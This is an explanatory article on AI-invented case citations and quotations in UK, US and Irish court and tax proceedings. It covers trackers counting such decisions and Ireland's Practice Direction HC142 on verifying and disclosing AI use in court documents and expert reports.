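*HMRC v Gunnarsson* concerned £12,918 of coronavirus support for self-employed people. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* (2025) describes how the taxpayer, who represented himself, sent HMRC a draft outline of his argument that referred to three tribunal decisions. An AI tool had invented all three, and HMRC spotted them, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*. Looking up the decisions would also have revealed this, but he would still have lost, because the Upper Tribunal found in *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025) that he had been a director or employee of a company and so did not qualify as self-employed.

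Accountants have made similar mistakes. In an appeal by a Mr Elden, HMRC complained that his accountants' written argument contained inaccurate case summaries and irrelevant authorities. Ross Martin's *Accountants' misuse of AI in FTT case* reports that the accountants did not admit using AI until they had seen the draft judgment, and that they blamed rushed final editing and document control. Checking that the cited cases existed would not have caught inaccurate summaries of real ones. Somebody had to read the decisions, and the final version had to be frozen early enough to leave time for that.

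*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a court document. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented and fined the lawyer $1,000. Rerunning the quotation check on the corrected draft would have caught the quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions.

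Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions that mention material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools.

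The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and later additions may raise it. The database also misses many cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts don't spot every invented case or mention every one they spot, and that most US state trial decisions are hard to find. A drop in invented cases also doesn't necessarily mean a drop in misgrounded citations.

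Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* contained 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries by 28 October 2026. It provisionally attributes 64% to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. These shares don't show which group makes errors more often, because nobody knows how many documents each group prepared with AI.

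### Ireland's direction on AI in court documents

Some courts now regulate how people prepare documents as well as punishing false ones. Ireland's High Court issued Practice Direction HC142 on 29 July 2026, effective 1 September. McCann FitzGerald's *Practice Direction HC142* links the direction to *Guerin v O'Doherty*, an Irish appeal. AI-generated submissions in that case cited authorities that did not exist (McNicholas, 2026, *AI in High Court Documents*).

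The direction covers civil pleadings, submissions, affidavits, witness statements and expert reports. It sets different rules for different types of document and doesn't require people to disclose AI use in every one, according to the law firm Beauchamps. The court can direct a party to disclose whether it used generative AI, and a breach can lead to a costs order, the loss of the claim or a referral to the lawyers' regulator, as Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI* reports. Affidavits and witness statements used as evidence need a set declaration, according to DSBA's *Notice* (2026).

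The rule on expert reports requires more than verification. According to an article on Mondaq, a report must reflect the expert's own opinion, expertise and reasoning. It should also contain a declaration that the expert did not use generative AI to produce the substantive content, which includes drafting, analysis and interpretation. An expert who has used it must disclose how and how much, so that the court can decide what weight to give the report.

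A tax specialist who thoroughly reviewed an agent's analysis and agreed with all of it still could not honestly make that declaration, because the reasoning would not be the specialist's own. The direction doesn't formally apply to Ireland's Tax Appeals Commission, but the same article advises following it there, partly because the Commission's procedures tend to mirror the High Court's. If a file may lead to expert evidence, the expert should form and write an opinion before seeing the agent's draft. If the expert used the agent to find sources, the action log can show exactly what the agent contributed.
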